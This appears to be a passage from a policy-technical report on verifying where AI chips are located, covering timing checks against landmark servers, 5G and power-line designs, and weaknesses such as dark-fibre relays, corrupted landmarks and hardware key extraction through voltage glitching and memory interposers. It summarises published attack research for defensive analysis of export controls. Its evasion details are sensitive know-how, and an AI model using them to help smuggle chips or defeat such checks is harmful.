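| What the attacker could do | Internet speed it assumed | Median miss | Possible with signed challenges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add delay | Two-thirds of light speed, as in fibre | 6,300 km | Yes |
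| Add delay | One-third of light speed | 3,800 km | Yes |
| Add or remove delay | One-third of light speed | 1,100 km | No |
| Add or remove delay, knowing its own delay to each landmark | Calculated for each landmark | 700 km | No |

A timed signature on a fresh random number rules out the attacks in the last two rows if the landmark keeps its own record of when it sent the challenge. Abdou and colleagues recommended random numbers for this reason, but noted that they don't stop an attacker from adding delay.

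The added-delay results carry over to signed challenges and improve on the earlier attack. Assuming a more realistic internet speed was alone enough to reduce the median miss by 40%. But these results matter only for verifiers that estimate a position, not for those that set an upper limit on distance, as the Osaka scheme does.

Overlap size would be an unreliable test for forgeries even with signatures. Abdou and colleagues considered rejecting any machine whose overlap exceeded 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. That rule would have rejected 8% of honest machines and accepted 71% of attackers who could add or remove delay. Their data imply that it would also have accepted 42% of attackers who used the older method and could only add delay.

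Calibrating distances to ordinary internet speeds creates another weakness that signatures do not fix. An attacker with a faster connection than the verifier expected could make a chip appear closer than it is without forging any timing. IAPS suggests converting delay into distance with a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements between landmarks. This makes the circles smaller and more useful, but about one measurement in twenty was already faster than the curve allows. At an assumed four-ninths of light speed, a 10-millisecond reply converts to 667 km, but over a straight private fibre the chip could be 1,000 km away.

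### Location tests on rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes June 2026 tests on real Nvidia chips in commercial data centres. The researchers used landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices whose positions are public.

169 devices obtained timings for a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. The researchers discarded one reply time of under a millisecond because the device's registered position was much too far away for that. The nearest remaining device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip at most 79 km away at fibre speed. Combining the distance bounds from all the remaining devices placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoy locations.

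An older V100 chip was farther from any landmark, and its tightest bound was 298 km. The combined result came within 270 km of the declared site. In an earlier run, a machine in Sofia timed its own connections to 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That run could not rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

The B200 result matters most for chip verification, because it shows that a machine in a working data centre can reply to a nearby landmark in under a millisecond. A reply that fast leaves very little time for a relay over fibre. However, the timed replies were ordinary unsigned network responses, so a proxy at the same address could have produced them. The hardware fingerprint does not prevent this, because the software records it separately from the timed reply. The researchers also did not test an operator trying to deceive the landmarks. Their results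 therefore give a good idea of how precise timing can be on an honest network, but little evidence of how well it would resist a relay.

### Replacing the internet with 5G

Rajaraman and colleagues propose taking the server and the public internet out of the timed path. In their design, 5G CATS, the chip's package contains a 5G radio, and a licensed carrier runs a private base station at each approved site as the landmark. The verifier would check the carrier's records of where the chip connected, so a smuggler would have to relay the hidden chip's messages to an approved base station.

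The researchers tested the timing in simulation. Each simulated cell had one chip, 300 metres from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. They ran 1,000 checks in each of 20 cells, first with an ordinary 5G configuration for bulk data, then with settings that approximate a low-latency service for uses such as remote surgery. In both cases, the verifier set its limit so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass. They modelled a relay by adding the delay of a given length of fibre on the chip's side of the radio link.

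| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Relay the slack could hide, by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Replies rejected with a 250 km relay | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Replies rejected with a 1,000 km relay | 0.4% | 100% |
| Shortest tested relay at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

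Ordinary 5G performs so badly because a device can send only in the slots that the base station assigns, and in this configuration a slot came once every 10 milliseconds. A reply that a relay delays by a few milliseconds often still goes out in the same slot. A 750 km relay should add 7.5 milliseconds, but it added less than 1 millisecond to the median. The low-latency settings offered a slot every 1.25 milliseconds, so almost all of a relay's delay showed up in the result.

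For ordinary 5G, the formula gives nearly twice the distance at which every relayed reply failed. It assumes that a relayed reply can match the fastest honest one, but only 2 of the 20,000 honest replies came close to that time. It also assumes that the relay's delay adds directly to the total, which slot scheduling prevents. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore call it an estimate and not a security guarantee. Their relays used ordinary fibre, but over a link at the full speed of light, a relay could hide 390 km of distance within 2.60 milliseconds of slack.

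The slack depends more on the carrier's settings than on the distance between the verifier and the base station. The low-latency design left enough slack to hide 973 km with 1-millisecond slots and 165 km with slots an eighth as long. Adding 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the carrier's core network raised the slack only from 2.60 to 2.62 milliseconds, because the fibre delays every reply by about the same amount and the verifier can allow for that in advance.

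PowerCATS, which Heinrich-Barna, Chen and colleagues published earlier in 2026, sends its timing messages over power lines. 5G CATS, which shares two authors with PowerCATS, compares the systems by how far the verifier can be from an honest chip and still distinguish it from an attacker 3,000 km away whose signals travel at the speed of light. The maximum was 1,410 km for low-latency 5G and between 291 and 619 km for PowerCATS, depending on its settings. Ordinary 5G failed at every distance because its limit of 56.40 milliseconds is well above the 20 milliseconds the attacker needs.

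The 5G design's advantage in this comparison is less clear than it looks. Rajaraman and colleagues read the PowerCATS figures from published graphs, which were plotted from a formula that assumes no queuing and a constant error rate. The 5G figures come from a simulation that includes scheduling. Real power lines are noisy, so PowerCATS might do worse in practice, but the 5G design has not been tested in real conditions either.

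The simulator lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should make replies faster. It also assumed ideal radio conditions and a single chip, so simulated replies should be faster than those in a real data centre with thousands of chips. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore do not claim that a real cell would be better or worse. They did not simulate the check against the carrier's records. Public networks almost always run ordinary 5G, so each approved site would need its own low-latency cell. The system also could not cover existing chips that lack the radio.

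They also leave open how a verifier could calibrate its limit without interference from the chip's owner. An owner could gain by slowing the honest replies during calibration, because the verifier would set the limit too high and every extra millisecond would allow another 100 km of relay.

### When honest chips fail

At a 99.9% pass rate, about 100 of 100,000 honest chips would fail a single round of checks, and each chip faces many checks. How the verifier handles a failure therefore matters as much as the limit itself.

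When a chip fails a check, PowerCATS erases its key, which permanently disables the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated replies. Within 1,000 checks, it would have disabled 9 of 20 honest chips on ordinary 5G and 11 of 20 on low-latency 5G. Such losses are expected even if only one check in a thousand fails at random, because a chip then has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks.

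The proposed alternative to the permanent lock is a series of short leases. Each time a chip passes a location check, the verifier sends it signed permission to keep computing until a certain time. A chip that fails stops when its lease expires and resumes after its next pass. On the same data, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check.

Leases alone would not reliably stop a smuggler with a short relay, though. On low-latency 5G, a 150 km relay fails only 27% of checks, so the hidden chip would still renew its lease most of the time. The verifier therefore also counts failures and flags any chip that fails 9 or more of its last 1,000 checks. If failures by honest chips are independent, this should produce a false alarm in about one in a million periods of 1,000 checks.

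| Length of relay | Chips flagged within 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| None (honest) | 0 of 20 |
| 50 km | 14 of 20 |
| 100 km | 20 of 20, after a median of 374 checks |
| 300 km | 20 of 20, within 9 checks |

Counting failures thus catches relays much shorter than the 260 km that a single check could miss. But the evidence for a low false-alarm rate is weak. The researchers tested the limits on the same replies they used to set them, and 20 chips are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. A busy network could also delay several honest replies in a row, so failures might not be independent.

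A verifier that judges a chip by the fastest of several replies would need a tighter limit than one that uses a single reply. A 250 km relay fails 98.8% of single checks, but it would pass about one time in five if the verifier applied the same limit to the fastest of 20 independent replies. IAPS recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, which would protect honest owners from a temporary network fault.

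None of these figures is a false-rejection rate for signed checks on real AI chips. Rajaraman and colleagues chose their rate of 0.1% in advance and adjusted the limit to match. IAPS's estimate of perhaps more than half came from informal experiments with the stricter vacuum-speed limit. Abdou and colleagues' 8% came from a rule about the size of an area, not from a deadline for replies. Measuring how many honest owners would fail the check under a given limit would require a trial on chips whose locations are already known.

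### Leased fibre and close borders

Studies of internet geolocation have mostly assumed that attackers do not lease dark fibre to avoid the internet's detours and queues. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson, who wrote in 2013 that their method assumed no private network between the sites was much better than the internet, and that providers who rent dark fibre might undermine this assumption.

The attack is cheapest when the two sites are a short distance apart across a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip that its owner registers in Gdansk, Poland, and runs in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 km away. A relay over a straight fibre between the two places would add only 1 millisecond. IAPS estimates that leasing the line would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At its prices per mile, that would pay for a line of 78 miles, or about 125 km, which would add 1.25 milliseconds.

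The line serves a whole site because the signed replies are tiny. Split across 1,000 chips, it would cost about $8 to $117 per chip per month. An organisation that already leases fibre along the route would pay almost nothing extra.

To rule out Kaliningrad with a landmark in Gdansk, the verifier would need a signed reply in less than 1 millisecond, or 0.67 milliseconds if it assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The B200 replied in 0.79 milliseconds, excluding signing time, which would meet the first limit but not the second. The simulated low-latency 5G system accepts replies of up to 5.72 milliseconds, so it could not rule out Kaliningrad with a single check. It would have to count failures over repeated checks, and it took a median of 374 checks to flag a 100 km relay this way.

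Relays across other borders would add more delay. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a direct relay between them would add 6 milliseconds. A relay across the Taiwan Strait would be harder to detect, because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point and the relay could add as little as 1.3 milliseconds. IAPS recommends especially dense landmarks in Taiwan and South Korea. For data centres close to a border, it also suggests adding digitally signed satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. These would be harder to forge than ordinary GPS, but they would require an antenna at the site, and an attacker might still be able to record and replay them.

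IAPS's two documents differ on how serious a threat dark fibre is. According to the 2024 report, leasing a line would probably not be much of a challenge for covertly or openly adversarial attackers. A later memo says that such attacks require significant resources and specialised knowledge, and risk detection. The 2024 view is more convincing for a crossing as short as Kaliningrad to Gdansk, where the lease is affordable and the attack needs only modest slack in the limit. The memo's view is more plausible over longer distances, where the lease costs more and the attack needs a looser limit.

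Detection is also difficult. IAPS suggests examining the route with traceroute, a tool that lists the machines a message passes through, and asking internet providers for their records. But a trace from the landmark would end at the proxy, where the chip is supposed to be, and would not show the private line beyond it. Investigators would have to find that line through the company that leases it or by inspecting the site.

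## Compromised, coerced and imitated landmark servers

An attacker who controls the landmark can change the recorded time, whereas a relay over leased fibre must still get a real signal back to the landmark in time. In the Osaka example, a reply from Shanghai takes 48.48 milliseconds. If the landmark reports 9.33 milliseconds, the delay bound shrinks from 4,848 km to 933 km, and the chip passes as though it were in Tokyo. The chip's signature is still valid because it covers the challenge but not the arrival time.

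A chip's owner can only lengthen a delay, but a dishonest measurer can report any figure, as Sheng, Sevani and colleagues point out in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024). An intruder who can only read a landmark's data may still be able to fake a chip's location. If the intruder learns a challenge before the landmark sends it, the hidden chip can sign it early and a proxy near the landmark can deliver the signature on time.

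Honest landmarks elsewhere give limited protection against a false short time, because slow replies to them cannot disprove it. The lie would show if the circles of possible locations around two landmarks failed to overlap, but the chip's owner can prevent that by delaying replies to the honest landmarks. The verifier would then see only a suspicious pattern, in which the chip answers one landmark quickly and all the neighbouring ones slowly.

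### Ways to corrupt a landmark

To break into a landmark server remotely, an attacker needs a flaw in its software or an administrator's password, and can work from abroad. If all the landmarks run the same software, one flaw may expose them all. IAPS notes that landmarks are ordinary servers, as open to attack as any other, and proposes restricting each one to running only the programs a landmark needs.

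To gain physical access to a landmark server, an attacker needs someone in the building and has to repeat the effort at each site. That person can access the server's memory without going through its software defences, so IAPS recommends locked cages as well as hardened software.

Neither measure helps much if a government orders the data-centre host to cooperate, or if someone bribes or threatens a technician who has the keys. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) treats coercion as a normal risk of where a server is located. Tor and Nym, networks that conceal who is communicating with whom, send traffic through several jurisdictions so that a state that controls the servers on its own territory cannot watch the whole route.

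An attacker can also impersonate a landmark. If the real landmark signs its reports to the verifier, the attacker has to steal its key, because diverting its internet traffic is not enough. Interception is a practical problem where nobody checks signatures. Izhikevich, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations*, had to allow for networks that intercept queries to the root servers, the top-level directories of internet names. Some of these interceptors return the genuine server's identifier. Kohls and Diaz propose that the two machines agree on a secret beforehand and mix it into each reply, so that an interceptor on the route cannot answer early.

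Tampering with the landmark's clock is a crude method. The clock would have to run at about a fifth of its proper speed to measure 48.48 milliseconds as 9.33, and any comparison with another clock would reveal this. Altering the records of selected chips is much harder to notice.

An attacker can also fool the verifier with a false record of a landmark's position, even if the landmark reports its timings accurately. If the verifier's records place a landmark in Osaka when it is in Shanghai, a chip in Shanghai will reply quickly and pass as being near Osaka. Izhikevich and colleagues show how easily such errors arise by accident in RIPE Atlas, which supplied the landmarks for the tests on rented GPUs. They looked for replies that would have had to travel faster than light in fibre. Between January 2019 and April 2026, at least 731 devices, or 2.4%, were probably not where their operators had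 registered them. About half were at least 1,000 km away. One device registered in Germany began replying as if it were near Bangkok in 2022, and its operator didn't change the entry to Brunei until April 2023.

Devices in hosting companies' networks were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be somewhere other than their reported location. This matters for chip verification because a verifier that rents servers as landmarks relies on the hosting company to report their locations. An attacker could also falsify locations deliberately. *WILD Attack*, by Zhu, Han and colleagues, describes remotely corrupting tables of Wi-Fi access point locations by submitting false reports to the companies that maintain the tables.

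### Shifting an estimate by 700 km

*ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for checking that a cloud provider keeps a customer's backup in the agreed place. The system combines delays measured from several landmark servers at known locations and uses SGX, a protected area in Intel processors, to measure the provider's computing time. Intel has since removed the trusted clock from SGX's Linux software. According to IAPS, Jiang and colleagues showed that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km.

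That shift is more than the distance from Qingdao to Seoul and several times the distance from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, but less than half the distance from Shanghai to Tokyo. It could be larger under other schemes, because it depends on how many landmarks there are and how large the false delays are. Honest landmarks reduce the error in a position estimate, but they offer no protection if the verifier passes a chip based on one short delay. A single dishonest landmark in Osaka could then get a chip passed wherever in the world it was.

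### Designs that allow for dishonest measurers

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in networks with no central authority, where any participant may lie about its own position or the times it measures. In VerLoc, participants time each other. A public random number, drawn after everyone has registered, determines who measures whom, so an attacker cannot choose who measures it. Each participant exchanges 200 timing messages with each of at least 40 to 80 others and keeps the fastest result for each.

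The system then finds the position that best fits all the times and gives each machine a confidence score, which is the share of its measurements that imply a plausible speed for internet traffic in both directions. Unlike a pure delay bound, this method treats slow replies as evidence against a claim, so it can detect the suspicious pattern described above. It assumes that most participants are honest.

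In simulations of 1,000 machines in 15 European countries with no attackers, VerLoc's median error was 103 km, and it identified the right country 92% of the time. On the real Nym network, the median error for 943 European machines was 60 km, although Kohls and Diaz had to rely on operators to report the true locations. They then simulated attackers who all claimed to be in the wrong country and coordinated the false times they reported.

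| Share of machines lying | False locations accepted | Honest machines rejected | Honest machines accepted and placed in the right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 100 | 2 of 900 | 756 of 900 |
| 20% | 0 of 200 | 23 of 800 | 627 of 800 |
| 25% | 0 of 250 | 58 of 750 | 555 of 750 |
| 30% | 3 of 300 | 105 of 700 | 476 of 700 |

Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc withstands about 20% of liars. Above that, honest participants suffer before false claims start to get through.

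BFT-PoLoc instead sets an upper limit on how far the target could be from its claimed position, which is closer to what chip verification needs. Each measurer's delay bound implies such a limit in every direction. To withstand fewer than *k* liars, for any *k*, the system sorts the limits for each direction and uses the *k*-th smallest. At least one of the *k* smallest must come from an honest measurer, so the chosen limit is at least as large as an honest one. The proof requires that honest measurers never convert a delay into too short a distance.

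The system is less accurate because it discards its tightest bounds even when no one has lied. Sheng and colleagues tested it on machines in the United States and on 206 machines in neighbouring countries and the Caribbean that claimed to be there. They rejected any claim that could be wrong by more than 1,000 km. When all the measurers were honest, this caught every false claim, but it also rejected 5% of honest machines with 450 measurers, 15% with 37 and 20% with 22. They report a classification error of 12% when 2% of the measurers lied. They thought the system might cope with up to 10% lying if it ignored a 60-degree range of directions, but an attacker could use the directions it ignores.

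Those results also rely on ordinary internet speeds, which a fast private line can beat. When Sheng and colleagues used the speed of light in fibre instead, only 67% of honest machines met the 1,000 km limit, even with 450 honest measurers.

Neither VerLoc nor BFT-PoLoc transfers easily to AI chips. Of IAPS's several dozen landmarks, only a few would be close enough to any one chip to rule out that it is in forbidden territory. If there are three, one dishonest landmark makes up a third of them, a larger share than either design withstood in tests. Assigning landmarks at random also doesn't help much when there are only three to choose from.

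The attacker can also choose which landmark to corrupt. Roeschlin and colleagues used timings between 152 internet hosts to simulate groups of colluding machines. Accomplices made detection much less likely when they were near the false location, but made little difference near the true one. A smuggler would therefore gain most from controlling the landmark beside the data centre where the chip is supposed to be. Research on sensor networks, where devices locate themselves using radio beacons that may send false information, has produced voting rules and median-based methods. However, *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) finds no generally accepted solution there either.

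### How many landmarks must agree

With so few landmarks, the verifier's decision rule matters more than the statistics. Suppose three landmarks are each close enough to pass a chip, and each link to an honest chip fails independently 5% of the time. If one pass is enough, an honest chip fails only when all three links fail, so it passes with probability

1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%

If two must agree, it passes when all three links work or exactly two do:

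0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%

| Landmarks that must agree | Landmarks an attacker needs to pass a hidden chip | Landmarks an attacker needs to fail an honest chip | Honest chips that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 99.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 85.7% |

Out of 100,000 honest chips, about 12 would fail a check under the first rule and 725 under the second. Requiring two servers to agree is probably worth the extra failures if a failed check leads to a second attempt rather than a locked chip. But the failures may not be independent. If they all came from the data centre's own connection, the three links would fail together and every rule would pass 95% of honest chips.

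Requiring landmarks to agree also helps more when they can't all be compromised in the same way. Suppose there are three landmarks and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each. The chance of a false pass is about 3% if one landmark is enough and 0.03% if two must agree. If one password opens all three and the attacker has a 1% chance of stealing it, the chance of a false pass is 1% no matter how many must agree.

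Izhikevich and colleagues used a similar rule in the opposite direction. They flagged a device as misplaced only if its replies to root servers run by at least two operators were impossibly fast. If they had relied on a single server, they would have wrongly flagged 53 devices near Santiago, Chile, because one root server's operator had listed it in Concepción. The operator later tentatively agreed that the server was probably in Santiago.

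### Where to put them

The obvious way to protect landmarks is to keep them far from the state whose chips the verifier is policing, but the timing limits how far back they can go. Suppose a chip is *g* km from the nearest forbidden territory, and the landmark is *L* km from the chip in exactly the opposite direction. A chip in forbidden territory would be at least *L* + *g* from the landmark, so the verifier can accept any reply that is quicker than a round trip over that distance in fibre. With fibre at six-ninths of the speed of light, internet traffic at four-ninths at best, and no allowance for signing time, an honest chip passes if

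*L* ÷ 4 ≤ (*L* + *g*) ÷ 6, or *L* ≤ 2*g*

At two-ninths of light speed, the slow end of the measured range, the limit is *L* ≤ *g* ÷ 2. For a chip in Gdansk, 100 km from Kaliningrad, the landmark can be at most 50 to 200 km away, depending on the speed, even in the best direction. A landmark in Warsaw would be useless because Warsaw is about 280 km from both cities. For a chip on the Taiwanese coast, 130 km from the mainland, the limit is 65 to 260 km, which leaves few options outside Taiwan itself.

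IAPS warns that landmarks within "striking distance" of a hostile state are easier to take over. Its example is landmarks inside China, which would improve position estimates but would be physically accessible to the Chinese military. Those landmarks would add little for a verifier that uses only upper limits on distance. A quick reply to a server in Shanghai would prove that a chip was in China, but a careful smuggler would delay the reply. Unless the verifier had the wrong position for the server, capturing it would not help a chip pass either, because any circle around Shanghai includes part of China.

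Landmarks are hardest to place in permitted areas close to a border. If two landmarks must agree, cities such as Gdansk and Taipei each need at least two nearby. Each server costs only a few thousand dollars a year. It is harder to find hosts that are close to each other but that no single intruder, court order or bribe could compromise together.

### When one company runs every landmark

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on delays to servers it runs itself, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A single operator can inspect its own sites, keep accurate records of where its servers are and repair them all quickly. On RIPE Atlas, where thousands of volunteers and organisations look after their own devices, more than half of the corrected entries had been wrong for at least 13 weeks.

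Agreement between landmark servers is much weaker evidence of a chip's location when the servers share administrators and software. An attacker who compromises one server may be able to compromise the others in the same way, and an intruder or employee with central access could alter the results without touching any landmark. Separate operators would restore some of the protection, provided that each signs its own measurements and the verifier checks those signatures itself.

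A sole landmark operator would also have power over honest owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that restrict their own operation unless a trusted landmark confirms they are in an allowed place. Whoever runs the landmarks can decide which places are allowed, and could disable a particular chip by not answering it. The paper suggests hiding each chip's identity from the landmark. This could work for a chip that locks itself, but it conflicts with a registry check, where the verifier has to know which chip replied.

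It also suggests having chips trust landmarks run by several states. If a reply from any one state is enough, no state can disable a chip alone, but one corrupt state can keep a smuggled chip running. Requiring two of three states to agree would stop any single state from doing either, but two working together still could.

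## Laboratory extraction of device keys

A smuggler who copies a chip's device key can have a proxy near the landmark sign in the chip's place, without needing a fast cable or a dishonest landmark. The timing check is therefore no more secure than the key, and chip makers designed most of the key's protection for a different kind of attacker.

### Where the key sits

A device key has two mathematically linked halves. The chip makes signatures with the private half, and anyone can check them using only the public half. The public half can't be used to imitate the chip, so an attacker has to extract the private half from the hardware or, if the manufacturer kept a copy, steal that.

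Manufacturers can burn a secret key into a chip's fuses, microscopic links that an electric current alters permanently. The fuses hold the key even when the power is off, so someone with a good enough microscope may be able to read it. Alternatively, manufacturers can build in a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The chip derives its key from this circuit each time it starts, so it stores no key while it is off, although the key still exists inside it while it runs.

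Nvidia publishes few details about how the H100's security works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced it together from patents, driver code and their own experiments (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture, and only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, can read it.

The identity key does not sign attestations directly. When the chip starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which signs the reports. To link a report to Nvidia, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates:

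1. The root certificate belongs to Nvidia. The verifier uses its own copy, in case the machine supplies a false one.
2. The model certificate covers the type of chip.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the Nvidia authority that issues identities to individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate belongs to one chip.
5. The attestation certificate, which the chip's identity key signs, covers the attestation key.

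The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates. It then compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with Nvidia's reference values. The result shows which GPU signed the report and what firmware it runs, but not where the GPU is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out.

With this design, the harm from a theft depends on which key is stolen. A thief who obtains only the attestation key can imitate the chip for as long as the verifier accepts that version of the firmware. A thief who obtains the identity key could also certify new attestation keys and claim to run any firmware.

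### Four ways to attack a chip

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is handling. An attacker who records these variations while the chip makes many signatures with the same key may be able to work out the key statistically. A smuggler owns the chip and can make it sign as often as he likes. Gu and colleagues cite research on electromagnetic emissions from Nvidia GPUs, which suggests that such variations can be measured. Isolating the signal of one small security processor on a chip that draws hundreds of watts would be much harder than measuring the chip's overall emissions.

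An attacker can also briefly disturb the chip's voltage or clock so that it skips an instruction or gets a calculation wrong. If the error occurs during a security check, the chip may accept code it should have rejected. Hackers have broken the security of several game consoles this way.

An attacker can also place a device called an interposer between a processor and its memory to record or redirect the traffic. Current server processors encrypt this traffic, but the encryption has a weakness that can make the recordings useful to an attacker.

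Finally, an attacker can open the package and examine the silicon itself. According to Tee and Happel, an attacker could extract a GPU's keys with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which cuts and modifies tiny structures. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks technically difficult and very likely to damage the chip permanently, because modern GPUs consist of many densely connected layers. That risk matters more to a smuggler than to someone who only wants the secret, because the smuggler wants to use the chip afterwards and the key authenticates only the chip it came from.

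| Attack | Access | Skill and equipment | Risk to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring power or emissions | Close to the running chip, usually on an exposed board | Statistical expertise; standard electronics laboratory | Low |
| Disturbing voltage or clock | The board that powers the chip | Expert preparation, then largely automatic; inexpensive electronics | Usually low, since a reset undoes most failures |
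| Probing memory links | The slots between processor and memory | Electronics and software skills; from under €50 to about $1,000 | Low |
| Imaging the opened chip | The bare silicon | Specialist laboratory and staff | High |

Nvidia promises protection against only some physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the link between the GPU and the rest of the server, as within the scope of the design, and "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside it. This limit is reasonable for cloud customers, who can usually rely on the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines, but in location verification the suspected attacker may own the data centre.

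### The voltage attack on AMD

AMD's server processors contain a separate security processor that holds their keys and manages their encrypted memory. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes a 2021 attack on it. The researchers disturbed the supply voltage during start-up to make the security processor run their own code. They could then extract the keys the chip uses to prove its identity, and use them to forge attestations for firmware versions of their choice.

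Two features of the attack would suit a smuggler. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), an attacker whose attempt crashes the machine can reset it and try again. Once the researchers had found the right settings for a particular processor, further attacks on it needed no manual work, so a less skilled person could carry them out after an expert had done the preparation.

### Three memory attacks in 2025

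Three research teams with some members in common published interposer attacks on server processors in 2025. The attacks targeted trusted execution environments, protected areas that are supposed to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine.

| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
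| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used second-hand electronics. Extracting the key took no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM, a device that needs only limited access to a server's motherboard. It got around the software fixes Intel and AMD had used to counter BadRAM, an attack the same group published in 2024.

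The attacks work because the processors encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address has the same encrypted form until the encryption key changes. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and in TEE.fail that was enough to reconstruct a signing key. Intel once sold a version of its protected memory that varied the encryption with every write, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

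The most useful finding for judging how safe a device key is may be how little the equipment costs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. They did it for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated test equipment. An attack thought to require a well-funded laboratory may therefore cost less than a hundredth of the estimate, and a verifier would probably learn this only after someone had tried it.

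The manufacturers have mostly declined to add new protection. Intel said in October 2025 that it still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. The attack affects Intel products including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD plans no mitigation either, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

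### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia

TEE.fail could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, as SecurityWeek and other outlets reported. In this mode, a GPU shields customers' data and programs from the server's operator, but Nvidia's system depends on an Intel or AMD processor that offers the same protection. Chuang and colleagues carried out the attack without extracting a key from a GPU. They used the Intel key they had extracted to forge the processor's half of the evidence, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. Every check passed, even though customers' programs were running without any protection.

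The borrowed attestation would carry the other GPU's identity, so a location check would detect it if the check required a reply from a particular chip, but not if it required only a reply from some genuine Nvidia GPU.

Forged processor attestations are more dangerous when the server's ordinary processor handles the timing protocol on the GPU's behalf. The verifier might trust that processor because of its attestation that it runs approved software. An owner with a stolen Intel key could forge that attestation and run software that answers the timed challenges without the GPU. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the underlying problem, that an attacker can combine valid attestations from different machines, and proposes tying the attestations to a single physical machine. IAPS's rule that the processor may only relay messages signed by the GPU avoids the problem more directly.

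### Why a GPU's key may be harder to reach

The memory attacks would be hard to repeat on a GPU's own key. An interposer fits into the slots that connect a processor to its memory, but an H100's main memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections. The stolen Intel key also belonged to a program whose data passed through main memory, whereas a GPU's identity key goes from the fuses to SEC2 and probably never needs to leave the chip.

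That last point is an inference, because SEC2's firmware is secret. It matters because data in a GPU's memory is unencrypted while the GPU works on it, according to Gu and colleagues. If SEC2 ever stored part of a signing calculation in that memory, only the package would protect it.

The link between the GPU and the server is easier to tap, but Nvidia encrypts it differently from how Intel and AMD encrypt memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a value which changes with each message makes identical data look different every time. Attacks that rely on recognising repeated values therefore fail. Gu and colleagues found that this traffic leaks some information about commands and transfer sizes on an H100, but these leaks do not reveal the device key.

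The voltage attack on AMD is a more worrying precedent. AMD's security processor was also inside the package, but the researchers didn't have to open it because the package draws power from outside, as a GPU does. NVIDIA says it added countermeasures against such faults in the Turing and Ampere generations, which preceded the H100, and an on-chip root of trust in Hopper, the H100's generation. Such countermeasures generally make successful faults rarer, but an owner can keep trying for months unless the chip permanently locks itself after too many suspicious faults. That lock would also disable the chips of honest owners with unreliable power supplies.

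### One key at a time or every chip of a model

Extracting one key does not reveal any other, since each chip has its own. Whether a smuggler can afford to repeat the attack depends on the labour and on how many chips it destroys. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, a chip is worth *V*, and an attempt ruins the chip with probability *p*. The extra cost of each working chip with a copied key is then

(*c* + *pV*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

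If a chip is worth $30,000 and an attempt costs $1,000, each successful extraction costs about $2,600 on average when one attempt in twenty ruins the chip, and $32,000 when half do. Imaging would therefore probably ruin too many chips to be practical for a whole shipment, even if a laboratory could do it cheaply. Measurement and voltage attacks leave most chips intact.

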